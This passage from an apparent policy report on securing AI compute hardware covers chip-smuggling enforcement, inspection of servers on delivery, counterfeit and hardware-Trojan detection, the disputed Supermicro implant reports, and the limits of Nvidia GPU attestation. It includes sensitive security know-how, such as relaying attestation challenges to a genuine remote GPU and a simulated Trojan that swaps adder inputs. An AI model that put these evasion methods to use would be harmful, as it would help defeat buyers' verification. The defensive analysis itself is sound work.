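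An existing Treasury whistleblower program covers only some tips about smuggled chips. Debevoise's *FinCEN Proposes Whistleblower Program to Encourage Tips on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) notes that the program excludes violations of the Commerce Department's export controls. IAPS suggests that a tip might still qualify if it exposed money laundering or a breach of sanctions, but that a civil penalty from BIS alone would not count. Under the proposed rules, compliance staff and auditors who wanted a reward would also have to wait 120 days before reporting to the program, much longer than the three weeks or so that the alleged Supermicro shipments of spring 2025 took.

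Without waiting for Congress, a developer can require suppliers to display a hotline number in their warehouses and forbid them to punish anyone who calls. It can also pay for information that leads to missing hardware.

### Which sanctions have changed conduct

Political pressure led to the clearest recent change. Nvidia belongs to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia then announced its new software requirement for foreign neoclouds days before its chief executive faced a Senate hearing. Congressional leaders were about to attach a bill requiring chip tracking to the annual defense law. No court or agency had fined Nvidia over diversion, so the threat of legislation and the publicity probably mattered more than any existing penalty.

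An investigation may have had a similar effect in 2025. According to the Department of Justice's dates, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list a month after the request for records, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

Seizures seem to have had less effect on smugglers. Malaysian customs officers seized 72 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport in June 2026 and another 30, worth about $12.2 million, in October. Officials believe the same syndicate was behind both shipments and three other attempts, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). At a 50% premium, the profit from two successful shipments covers the loss of a third of the same size, so seizures alone deter smugglers only if officers stop more than one shipment in three.

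Nvidia also refuses to service or support diverted systems. This should make smuggled servers less valuable, but buyers evidently still want them. Greg Thomas, whose company monitors the grey market in chips, told Gerut that "the money is just too good".

The evidence for informant rewards comes from finance. Research on the SEC's reward program suggests that it reduced fraud in financial reporting and deterred insider trading, though IAPS describes the findings as tentative. They may not apply to chip resellers, many of which lack the assets and nearby regulators that banks and listed companies have.

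There appears to be no study of whether fines, listings or prison sentences have reduced chip smuggling. The charges against 17 people by November 2026 show that enforcement has increased, but the increase could equally be due to more smuggling. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) describes the Supermicro case as a failure of the industry's own controls, but one case doesn't show how many others those controls prevented. Black-market prices would be better evidence, because smugglers should charge a higher premium for the same chip if they come to fear punishment more. However, nobody seems to publish a consistent record of what Chinese buyers pay.

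## Inspecting hardware on delivery

Contract penalties help a developer only if it discovers a fault, and the best time to inspect the hardware is between delivery and payment. US sales law generally lets buyers inspect goods before accepting them.

Inspectors usually start with the cheapest checks. PJLA's *AS6171 Working Document* (2023), a checklist for assessing test laboratories, describes starting with the least costly, most effective and easiest inspections and building on their results. The table applies this order to AI servers. A data center's own staff can run the first five checks, the next four need a laboratory, and the last also needs the maker's design files. The times are rough estimates.

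| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Time and cost | Destroys the part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and shipping records | Opened crates, missing boxes, unexplained stops | Changes made before sealing | Minutes per pallet | No |
| Serial numbers | Invented, duplicate or previously sold numbers | Numbers copied from real units | Minutes, plus the maker's reply | No |
| Visual inspection | Used, repaired or re-marked parts | Anything inside a chip | Minutes per server, longer with a microscope | No |
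| Weight and board comparison | Dummies, and missing or extra components | Implants that look like ordinary parts | Minutes to an hour per board | No |
| Functional and performance tests | Dead, slow or mislabelled GPUs | Dormant circuits and light wear | A day or more, with all servers running at once | No |
| X-ray | A missing or wrong chip inside the package | Changes to the circuits | Minutes to hours per part | Usually not |
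| Acoustic microscopy | Cracks, gaps and sanding marks | Changes to the circuits | Minutes to hours per part | Usually not |
| Material analysis | New coatings and replated contacts | Alterations made at the factory | Minutes to hours per part | Depends on the method |
| Opening the package | False identity of the chip inside | Small circuit changes | Hours per part, plus the price of the part | Yes |
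| Imaging the circuits | Added or replaced logic | Some subtle changes | Days or much longer per chip | Yes |

### Checks a data center can run

#### Seals and shipping records

A server maker can close each crate with a numbered seal and send the buyer the numbers and photographs separately. Staff at the loading dock then compare the seals, count the boxes and look for unexplained stops in the carrier's records. These checks can show that someone opened a crate on the way, but they don't protect against a worker who tampered with a server before sealing the crate, or a thief with a good copy of the seal.

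A careful inspection also covers the paperwork. *Verification of Authenticity* (2020), the defense electronics company Curtiss-Wright's procedure for testing parts from independent distributors, requires inspectors to examine every part's documents and packaging. They look for misspelled words, missing logos, date codes that differ between the box and the part, and barcodes that don't match the text printed beside them, which anyone with a scanner can check.

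#### Serial numbers

The developer can send its list of serial numbers to the chip designer and the server maker, and ask which model each number belongs to and when that unit first shipped. The developer can use the answers to spot an invented number or a GPU sold as new that left the factory two years ago. Either company may refuse to name another customer, but it could still confirm whether it sold the unit to the developer's supplier.

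Labels are easy to copy, as the dummy servers in the Supermicro case showed. Staff should compare the serial number on each label with the one stored in the device's firmware, which software can collect from every server in minutes, and search for duplicate numbers. Someone with enough skill could alter the stored number too, so cryptographic attestation is a stronger check of identity. Checking serial numbers won't reveal tampering, because a tampered server keeps its real serial number.

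Some makers offer more detailed records. *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) describes an Intel engineer's presentation of a company program that gives customers data on the origin and integrity of various components. If such data included the serial number of each memory module and network card, a buyer could notice that someone had swapped one after the server left the factory.

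#### Visual inspection, weight and board comparison

Worn connectors, dust, scratched screws and traces of soldering flux are signs that a server sold as new has been used. Inspecting individual chips takes longer. Curtiss-Wright's inspectors use at least 20-times magnification. On chips that attach through a grid of solder balls, as data center GPUs do, they look for crushed or discoloured balls and for scratches running underneath them, which suggest that someone removed the chip from another board. A chip hides most of these balls once it is soldered in place, so a buyer of finished servers can see much less of this evidence.

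Two quick tests for false markings, wiping the surface with solvent and scraping it with a knife, don't suit GPUs well. Curtiss-Wright exempts laser-marked parts from the solvent test for re-marking, because solvents don't affect laser marks, and exempts metal-lidded parts from scraping. The fake RTX 4090 with etched markings would probably have passed a solvent wipe.

Weighing a server takes a minute and can expose an empty or incomplete one, but it won't detect an implant the size of a grain of rice. To look for implants, staff can photograph both sides of the circuit board and use software to compare the pictures with those of a genuine board. The genuine board must be the same revision, because makers often change small components between production runs. The maker then needs to explain each difference. This check could still miss an implant that looked like an ordinary component or sat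 between the layers of the board.

#### Functional and performance tests

Switching on every server immediately exposes any dummies. Staff can then check the number of GPUs and the amount of memory, and run demanding calculations for a day or more while recording speed, temperature and power use. Testing 10,000 GPUs takes about as long as testing ten, because they can all run at once. At a rental value of $2.50 per GPU-hour, testing 10,000 GPUs for a day uses $600,000 of computing time, but most operators would run similar tests anyway to find faulty machines.

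A cheaper GPU relabelled as an H100 can't match the real one's speed, so speed tests are very good at catching this fraud. They are worse at catching used GPUs. Transistors slow with age. *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, 2014) reports a simulation in which one path through a circuit became about 10% slower after one year and 17% slower after four. But chip designers leave a safety margin, so a worn GPU can still reach its advertised speed.

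Sensitive electrical measurements can reveal wear in used chips. In an experiment Guin describes, researchers took 49 electrical measurements from each of 313 microprocessors and then aged the chips artificially. A classifier trained only on new chips separated new from aged ones without error. Chip makers collect this kind of measurement during production, so they could use the method much more easily than a data center could. A data center can instead check the hours of operation logged by storage drives and the memory errors logged by many data center GPUs, though a dishonest seller may have replaced the drives or reset the logs.

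### Tests that need a laboratory

#### X-ray

Inspectors can X-ray a chip to see inside its package without opening it. *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (Tehranipoor, 2018) describes five samples that looked the same from outside, apart from scratches on two. X-rays showed that one had a different die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. A three-dimensional scan then showed that the same sample lacked a connection, probably to ground.

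An X-ray of an H100 could similarly show whether the processor is the right size and all the memory stacks are present. Staff would first have to remove the GPU module and its heat sink, which could affect the warranty. *Analyzing the Impact of X-ray Tomography on the Reliability of Integrated Circuits* (Dogan, Alam and colleagues, 2015) describes three-dimensional X-rays as showing detail down to about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre). The transistors in a modern GPU are far smaller, so this kind of scan can't show whether someone has altered the circuits.

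The laboratory also needs a genuine chip for comparison. If it has none, it can compare the samples with one another, but this wouldn't reveal a delivery in which every chip is the same fake. X-rays usually don't harm chips, although SAE International warns that they can damage certain types of device. Curtiss-Wright doesn't return a part to stock if its X-ray dose exceeded the manufacturer's limit.

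#### Acoustic microscopy

For acoustic microscopy, the laboratory puts the chip in purified water or alcohol and sends ultrasound through it. Air reflects sound differently from solid material, so cracks and gaps stand out in the image. The method can also reveal old markings or sanding beneath a new surface. It could help detect a GPU that someone has unsoldered and resold, because the heat of unsoldering can separate the layers of the package. But a laboratory can't easily test a chip that is still attached to a server board, and the image doesn't show individual transistors.

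#### Material analysis

X-ray fluorescence identifies the elements in a surface from the radiation they give off. In measurements reproduced by Guin, a chip taken from an old board had a thicker coating on its pins than genuine samples, and the coating contained some lead. Curtiss-Wright considers portable fluorescence scanners too inaccurate and doesn't accept them, so the method is poorly suited to checks at the loading dock. Infrared analysis can find residue from the sandblasting that counterfeiters use to remove markings. Material analysis is unlikely to detect tampering at the factory, because an altered chip would contain the same materials as any other.

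#### Opening the package

Technicians can dissolve a chip's plastic package with nitric or sulfuric acid, or cut it open, and then look for the maker's logo, design year and part number on the die. These markings are strong evidence of what the chip is, but the test destroys it. Curtiss-Wright opens three parts for each date code. Doing the same with GPUs that cost about $33,000 each would destroy about $99,000 of hardware per date code, not counting the laboratory's fee.

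Guin concludes that no single test detects every counterfeit. Checking the die and materials won't reveal that a GPU is used, for example, and checking for wear may not reveal that one has been relabelled. A laboratory therefore has to choose its tests according to the fraud it suspects.

### The SAE standards

SAE International publishes complementary standards for companies that handle or test electronic parts. *AS5553E Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2025) is for companies that build electronics, *AS6081A Counterfeit Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical (EEE) Parts* (2023) is for independent distributors, and AS6171 is for test laboratories. If a server maker bought voltage regulators from an independent distributor, the server maker could follow AS5553, the distributor could follow AS6081, and the laboratory that tested the regulators could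 follow AS6171.

AS6171 bases the amount of testing on a part's risk score, which depends on the supplier, how the part's failure would affect the product, and the consequences if the product fails (Azarian, 2022, *SAE AS6171*). An engineer at the company that will use the part then places it in one of five risk tiers, from very low to critical. Without this assessment, the laboratory treats the part as a moderate risk. The standard tests for a complex chip in that tier include visual inspection, X-ray, material analysis, opening the package and a basic electrical test.

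The standard lists 69 defects that could indicate a counterfeit, and its moderate tier has a target of 65% confidence of detection. Azarian, who chaired the committee responsible, said unbiased data on how well the tests work was still needed, so the 65% shouldn't be read as a measured success rate. A companion document, SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016), explains how to choose the tests that cover the most defects within a limit on time and cost.

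SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016) leaves gaps for AI developers. It excludes parts bought directly from a trustworthy authorised supplier with records back to the maker, which is how a careful developer buys most of its GPUs. It also wasn't designed to detect tampering, though some of its tests might. In 2022, the SAE committee was working on methods for testing tampered parts and whole assemblies such as circuit boards.

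Curtiss-Wright makes suppliers of finished circuit cards and systems responsible for keeping counterfeits out. It requires them to keep test records, but it doesn't require its own tests on these products or have to approve the records before shipment. A developer that took the same approach would be trusting its server maker to keep counterfeits out for nearly every component.

SAE also warns that "no amount of testing can confirm an item as authentic", because confirmation would require an unbroken record of custody back to the maker. Test results can justify rejecting a part, but a pass shows only that the laboratory found none of the problems it looked for.

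### How many accelerators to test

Suppose a delivery of 10,000 accelerators contains k bad units, and the developer picks n at random to test. Each bad unit has a chance of 1 − n/10,000 of being left out of the sample. The chance of missing all of them is therefore roughly:

(1 − n/10,000)^k

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer has to bring this down to 5%:

n = 10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

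If 1% of the units are bad, k is 100 and the developer needs to test about 300 units. If 0.1% are bad, it needs to test about 2,600. If only one unit is bad, it needs to test 9,500. The table gives the chance of finding at least one bad unit with these sample sizes and with three of Curtiss-Wright's.

| Units tested | 100 bad (1%) | 10 bad (0.1%) | 1 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Curtiss-Wright's sample for opening) | 3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
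| 45 (its sample for X-ray) | 36% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 122 (its sample for visual inspection) | 71% | 12% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 2,600 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 9,500 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 95% |

Curtiss-Wright applies its sample sizes to each date code, so a delivery with several date codes would get more tests than assumed in the table. Tehranipoor gives another common sample size, 116 parts, which provides 90% confidence that no more than 2% are bad. In a delivery of this size, 2% would still be 200 bad accelerators.

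The calculation assumes that a test always recognises a bad unit. If the test recognised bad units only 65% of the time, the developer would need about 450 tests instead of 300 to detect fraud affecting 1% of units. If only one of the 10,000 units were bad, testing all of them would still give only a 65% chance of finding it.

Destructive tests quickly become unaffordable as the sample grows. Opening 300 GPUs would destroy $9.9 million of hardware, and opening 2,600 would destroy about $86 million. If only one chip in an order of 10,000 had been altered, the developer would have to destroy 9,500 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

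Sampling works well against bulk fraud. A seller who passes off used GPUs as new needs to do it many times to make much money, and each one makes the sample more likely to include a fake. Under AS6171, the laboratory stops testing at the first sign of a counterfeit, and the customer decides whether to continue with a larger sample or the whole lot.

The developer can improve its chance of finding bad units by concentrating its tests on the riskiest shipments. If all 100 bad units are in one shipment of 1,000, testing 30 units from that shipment gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one, roughly the same as testing 300 from the whole delivery. Someone independent of the supplier should pick the units to test after they arrive.

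A spy may need to alter only one server in the right place, and inspecting a sample of servers will probably miss it. Checks for targeted tampering must therefore be cheap enough to run on every server, which rules out most laboratory tests.

### Finding altered circuits

A hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuits, is the hardest fault to find on delivery. Azarian points out that a Trojan must be able to pass all the usual manufacturing tests, and that typical functional tests and superficial inspections do little to detect one. A data center's acceptance tests are unlikely to catch a Trojan that the chip maker's own tests missed.

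Passing functional tests on delivery is weak evidence that a chip's circuits are unaltered. Heidary and Joardar (2026), in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, simulated a change that such tests would not reveal. An adder gives the same answer whichever order its inputs arrive in, so a malicious foundry could swap the input wires without causing an immediate error. The swap puts more strain on certain transistors, which wear out faster and eventually produce wrong results. After four simulated years, the average loss of accuracy was 14% for transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, and 51% for a type often used to recognise images. The researchers didn't build such a chip, and many data centers would replace their accelerators sooner.

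#### Comparing chips with their design files

Inspectors can instead look at the circuits directly. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers indicate smaller features on the chip.

The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so one team altered the design files. For each chip, it made ten changes at random positions. Four made it look as though someone had added a logic cell, a small block of transistors that performs a simple operation, where the design had only filler, and the other six as though someone had replaced one type of cell with another. A second team, which didn't know where the changes were, then had to find them.

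That team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to reach the layer containing the cells. It photographed the layer with an electron microscope, joined thousands of images and lined them up with the design. Software then searched for connections where there should have been filler, and compared each cell with others of the same type.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
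| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area | 2.1 mm² | 1.8 mm² | 1.1 mm² | 1.0 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Dirt was part of the difficulty, because a single speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells at that size, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). The researchers expect a clean room, better microscopes and machine learning to improve the results.

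This is the best experimental evidence that inspectors can find small changes in real chips, and it is encouraging for older designs. Inspecting a GPU would take much more work. The H100's processor has an area of 814 square millimetres, about 850 times the area examined on the 28-nanometre chip. At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph it, and the H100's smaller features would require sharper images. At the same error rate, inspectors would have to check about 245,000 false alarms for every billion cells. Faster microscopes or several working in parallel would help, but inspecting GPUs this way would still be a research project limited to a handful of chips.

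Inspection takes more work when a package holds several chips. An H100 has stacks of memory chips beside its processor, and newer accelerators join several processor dies in one package. An attacker could tamper with any of these chips, so a clean image of the main processor wouldn't rule out tampering elsewhere in the package.

Some changes might not appear in the images. Azarian notes that a Trojan can be as subtle as a different concentration of the impurities that control a transistor. Heidary and Joardar's attack changes the wiring between cells but not the cells, so a method that compares cells would probably miss it. A laboratory could trace the wiring by removing and photographing each layer, as SAE International's *AS6171/11 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Design Recovery Test Methods* (2016) describes, but that takes even more imaging.

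Both approaches work best with the maker's design files, which a customer is unlikely to get. A laboratory could instead compare images of the delivered chip with images of one known to be genuine. It would have to destroy the genuine chip too, and the comparison would not reveal a Trojan inserted at the foundry if both chips contained it, which they might.

#### Measuring power use

A less destructive option is to measure how a chip draws power or gives off radiation and compare the pattern with that of a genuine chip. *Power Spectrum Analysis-Based Counterfeit Screening* (Richman, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial system for this with ordinary laboratory instruments. Two of the paper's five authors worked for Chiplytics, the company behind the system, so independent tests would be useful.

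This kind of screening is more promising for counterfeits than for small Trojans. No two genuine chips behave identically, and Guin warns that large manufacturing differences can make good and bad chips hard to tell apart. A Trojan that altered a few cells among billions would have to produce a signal that stood out from this variation.

### The disputed implants on Supermicro boards

Outsiders find it hard to judge claims of hardware tampering in data centers, as the best-known allegation shows. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that the Chinese military had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro server motherboards during manufacturing in China. According to Fortune's (2018) summary, the chips looked like an ordinary signal component, and the boards went to companies including Apple. Security testers supposedly found the first implants while examining the servers of Elemental, a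 video company that Amazon was about to buy. The allegation is unrelated to the later smuggling case.

The companies denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. Apple (2018) said it had investigated each time Bloomberg contacted it over the previous year and had found "absolutely no evidence" to support the claims. It also told Congress in a letter that Bloomberg had given it no evidence. Amazon denied the story's claims about Elemental, and Supermicro said it had never found a malicious chip and no customer had told it of one. Fortune (2018) later reported that government agencies, officials and independent analysts had also rejected most of the story. Bloomberg stood by its reporting.

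Supermicro then hired an outside firm, reportedly Nardello & Co, to test its motherboards. The firm found no malicious hardware, DatacenterDynamics reports. This is useful evidence against widespread tampering, but Supermicro paid for the work, and testing a sample of boards can't rule out implants on a few boards sent to selected customers.

In 2021 Bloomberg published a second investigation, although experts had disputed the technical details of the first (Fortune, 2021). It cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials. Five of them described an FBI counterintelligence inquiry that began around 2012 and monitored a small group of Supermicro workers, according to a passage quoted in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (Schneier, 2021). Supermicro (2021) called the article "a mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and quoted the National Security Agency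 as saying that it "cannot confirm" that the incident ever occurred.

Readers can't question the anonymous officials or inspect the companies' internal investigations. Even an FBI inquiry, if there was one, would show only that agents had suspicions. The companies had a commercial reason to deny the story, but Apple would have taken a serious risk by making a false statement to Congress.

Physical evidence could settle much of the dispute. If someone produced one of the boards with a record of who had held it since manufacture, independent laboratories could X-ray it, remove the suspect component and compare the board with Supermicro's design files. Nobody appears to have publicly produced such a board in the eight years since the first report. That counts against the claim that many boards were compromised, since any of their owners could have come forward with one. It is weaker evidence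 against a small operation whose victims, or their governments, wanted to keep it secret.

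## Checking a chip's identity by cryptography

A buyer can use software to check the identity of every data center GPU in a delivery, without opening a server or removing a chip. The method, called attestation, relies on a secret key inside each chip. It costs so little that a developer can run it on every GPU in an order of 10,000 and repeat it while they are in service, which laboratory tests don't allow. But a smuggled GPU can pass, and so can a used one sold as new.

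### How attestation works

Attestation uses pairs of mathematically linked keys. The private key creates signatures, and the public key, which anyone can hold, checks them. Only a holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes the check.

The maker puts a different private key into each chip and signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to one of its products. To test a chip, a program called a verifier sends it a random number, and the chip returns the number with a signature. A forger can copy a serial number from a label but can't produce this signature, because the private key never leaves the chip.

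The random number, called a nonce, stops a forger from passing the check by replaying a genuine reply recorded earlier. Nvidia's GPUs use a protocol called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), whose nonces are 256 bits long. There are about 10^77 possible values, so an old reply has a negligible chance of matching a new challenge.

The reply also covers the chip's firmware. For each measured piece of firmware, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. The verifier compares these fingerprints, called measurements, with the maker's values for genuine firmware.

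*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) contrasts attestation with secure boot, in which a chip won't start firmware that the maker hasn't signed. Attestation requires the chip to hold a private key, and anyone who extracts that key can forge the chip's replies. Secure boot avoids this risk because the chip needs only a public key, which isn't secret.

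### A worked example: Nvidia's H100

Nvidia has published only parts of its design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the rest by intercepting the traffic between an H100 and its software. The process starts in the factory, where each GPU receives a unique Device Identity Key in tiny fuses that nobody can rewrite. Later, a buyer's check runs as follows:

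1. The verifier collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from Nvidia's driver. They form a chain in which each certificate carries a signature from the one above, up to Nvidia's root certificate.
2. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver, and checks every signature. It also asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
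3. The verifier sends a nonce and requests an attestation report. The GPU signs the report with a second key, which it derives from its fused secret and its firmware measurements.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then reads the report's 64 measurement records.
5. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for that version of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. If any measurement doesn't match, the GPU fails.

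A developer can run these steps on its own server or send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which makes the comparison and returns a signed result. An auditor can check Nvidia's signature on the result without access to the server.

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists everything in that result, including the nonce, the certificates, the firmware match, the hardware model, a unique device ID and whether debugging is switched on. It has no entry for the GPU's owner, export licence or location.

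Attestation on the H100 is part of confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's work so that whoever operates the server can't read it. The feature needs a suitable Intel or AMD processor in the same server. According to Nvidia release notes, the B200, H20 and H800 also support it. Nvidia designed the H20 and H800 for the Chinese market, so a valid reply can come from a chip that Nvidia lawfully sold in China, as well as from an H100 that was smuggled there.

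### From one chip to a whole server

All eight GPUs in a server could pass the cryptographic check even if someone had loaded malicious firmware onto the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), because their reports describe only the GPUs. The developer needs separate evidence about the rest of the machine.

Some other components, including the main processor, can also produce signed reports. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of its network cards and the switch chips that connect GPUs. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the GPU's report inside the main processor's signed report, so that nobody can later swap either for a report from another server. Each machine in that system repeats the check about every 72 minutes.

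In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) describes these tools as a patchwork. Aarne argues that they could cover a whole data center, but that someone must first write precise standards for doing so.

#### Platform certificates

A platform certificate lists the components a server contained when it left the factory. The maker signs the certificate and ties it to a key in the server's Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip. When the server arrives, the buyer's software reads the identities of the installed components and compares them with the list.

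NIST worked with Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel and other companies to build a demonstration of how to check a device's integrity. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022), draft guide SP 1800-34, divides the process into three stages: creating records at the factory, checking them on delivery and checking them again during use. The companies supplied laptops, general-purpose servers and hard drives, but their product list includes no AI accelerators. A developer should therefore ask its server maker whether the certificate lists each GPU, network card and memory module, or only the base server.

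The comparison works only for components that report an identity. Memory modules and drives usually do, but a voltage regulator doesn't, and neither would an implant disguised as one. The certificate also goes out of date whenever technicians replace a part. In a large cluster, where hardware fails daily, someone has to update the records after every repair or the software will raise constant false alarms.

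Ruiloba Portilla describes another protection for shipments, in which the server won't start until the customer enters a secret that only the customer and the manufacturer know. This would make it harder to load software onto the machine in transit, but it wouldn't stop a dishonest worker at the factory.

#### Hardware bills of materials and AMD's records

A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists the parts in a product and where they came from. AMD issues signed HBOMs for individual chips. A customer scans a barcode or enters a serial number and receives details such as the factory, production lot, wafer and the chip's position on that wafer. The customer can later send the record back to AMD to confirm that nobody has changed it.

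AMD's records describe manufacturing in unusual detail and could help investigators trace a bad batch. AMD also presents the service as a response to export violations, but the records cover only the steps from design to finished silicon, before the chip's first sale, so they can't show who owned it afterwards.

Customers should enter the number stored in the chip itself, because AMD would also return a genuine record for a copied barcode.

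#### Open designs

Gu and colleagues had to infer how parts of the H100 work because Nvidia keeps them secret. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra in 2022 to make this kind of security easier to examine. It is an open-source design for the section of a chip that holds its identity and measures its firmware. Chip makers can build it into their products, and outside researchers can check the published circuits and code for mistakes.

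An open design doesn't show that the foundry built the hardware correctly, so a buyer worried about malicious circuits would still need laboratory imaging. Chip makers also still issue the certificates for their own chips.

### What a valid reply proves

Nvidia says attestation proves that a GPU is genuine and running authentic Nvidia firmware. Strictly, it proves that the reply was signed with a key issued by Nvidia. The table shows the expected result of the check for different faults.

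| Fault | Likely result of GPU attestation |
|---|---|
| Older or cheaper chip relabelled as an H100 | Fails, or reports a different model |
| Altered GPU firmware | Fails, if the change affects something the GPU measures |
| Used GPU sold as new | Passes |
| Genuine chip moved to another circuit board | Passes, if the chip works there |
| Malicious firmware on the BMC | Passes |
| Malicious circuit added at the foundry | Probably passes |
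| Smuggled or stolen GPU | Passes, unless Nvidia has revoked its certificate |

Attestation is therefore strongest against outright fakes, but these are also what a data center is most likely to notice without it, when the machine is switched on. Attestation adds more protection against altered GPU firmware, because a GPU with altered firmware could run normally and pass every speed test.

A valid reply also doesn't show which machine it came from. A dishonest server could forward the challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere and pass back the answer. If the inspectors in the Supermicro case had accepted attestation results over the internet, the real servers in China could have supplied valid ones in place of the replicas.

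A developer with the servers in its own building can prevent most of this by disconnecting them from outside networks, switching on all the GPUs together and checking that each returns a different device ID. It should then store those IDs in its asset register so that it will notice if someone later replaces a GPU with another genuine one.

A developer that rents GPUs can't isolate the machines itself. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation to a network connection, and none prevented redirection to another machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a second signature from a security chip controlled by the data center operator. The developer would then know whose equipment had replied, if it trusted the operator.

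### Known weaknesses and the makers' responses

Researchers have repeatedly defeated the processor protections that GPU attestation depends on, sometimes with physical access to the server and sometimes with software alone. In several cases they could then produce false attestation results.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company's protections do not cover physical attacks of this type, and neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media. But AMD released firmware updates for a software flaw that ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. A developer should therefore check that a server has current firmware before trusting its reports.

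Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a customer who trusts its cloud provider's building and staff, but poorly suited to supply chain security, where the worry is often someone who handled the server before it arrived. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for organisations to certify their own machines, also leaves procurement security to the buyer. It suggests that the buyer reset certain identity data in the processor when installing the machine, so that earlier handlers can't use that data to forge reports.

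Thiergart and colleagues consider current accelerators inadequate for SL5. They want future accelerators to verify one another directly before exchanging data, without trusting the server around them, but warn that such features take years to develop.

### Dependence on the chip maker

Nvidia issues the keys, signs the certificates, publishes the reference values and runs the service that reports revoked certificates, so a developer has to trust Nvidia at every step. If a thief stole one of Nvidia's signing keys, or an employee misused one, a fake GPU could carry a valid certificate. If Nvidia signed malicious firmware by mistake and published its measurements as genuine, every GPU running that firmware would pass the check.

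Using another company's verifier only partly reduces this dependence. Intel runs its own verification service for servers with Nvidia GPUs, but the GPU's evidence still goes to NRAS, which compares it with Nvidia's reference values.

Outsiders also can't fully check how well Nvidia has secured the chip. Gu and colleagues read about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100, where software can see or change the chip's settings. With confidential computing on, 1,042 of them still returned data. No public document explains what all of these do, and the researchers asked Nvidia to describe them and explain why they need to stay accessible.

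NRAS also raises a privacy concern. Nvidia collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU that uses the service, and says it deletes the data once it no longer needs them. A developer that attested its whole fleet through NRAS would reveal to its main supplier how many GPUs it was running and roughly where. The same data could help Nvidia notice a diverted chip, though a smuggler's customer has little reason to use the service.

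The SL5 Standard calls for the most secure sites to have a network with no outside connections, which rules out a live revocation check. A developer could download the reference values in advance, since the IETF wiki shows that anyone can look them up by product and firmware release. It would have to carry revocation information into the site separately and accept that this information might be out of date.

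Nvidia can revoke a GPU's certificate even after it has sold the GPU. Revoking a stolen GPU's certificate would warn a later buyer who ran the check. But a mistaken revocation would make a lawful owner's GPU look suspect, and the owner would have to persuade Nvidia to reverse it. A developer could ask for a contract term that requires Nvidia to give notice and a reason before revoking the certificate of any GPU the developer owns.

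Researchers have suggested ways to depend less on the maker:

- **The buyer's own certificates.** Nvidia's BlueField-3 network processor has spare slots where a customer can install its own certificate chain. After inspecting the device once, the customer can use those certificates to recognise it later.
- **Timing fingerprints.** *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes recognising an individual GPU from small differences in how quickly its memory responds. This needs no key from Nvidia and can work on gaming cards. It could show that a GPU is the same one the developer measured last month, but it couldn't show that the GPU was genuine to begin with.
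- **Keys from the silicon.** Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, suggest generating a chip's main key from its own tiny physical variations, so that the buyer relies less on the manufacturer to create and protect it. This would require new chips.

### Would an ownership registry help?

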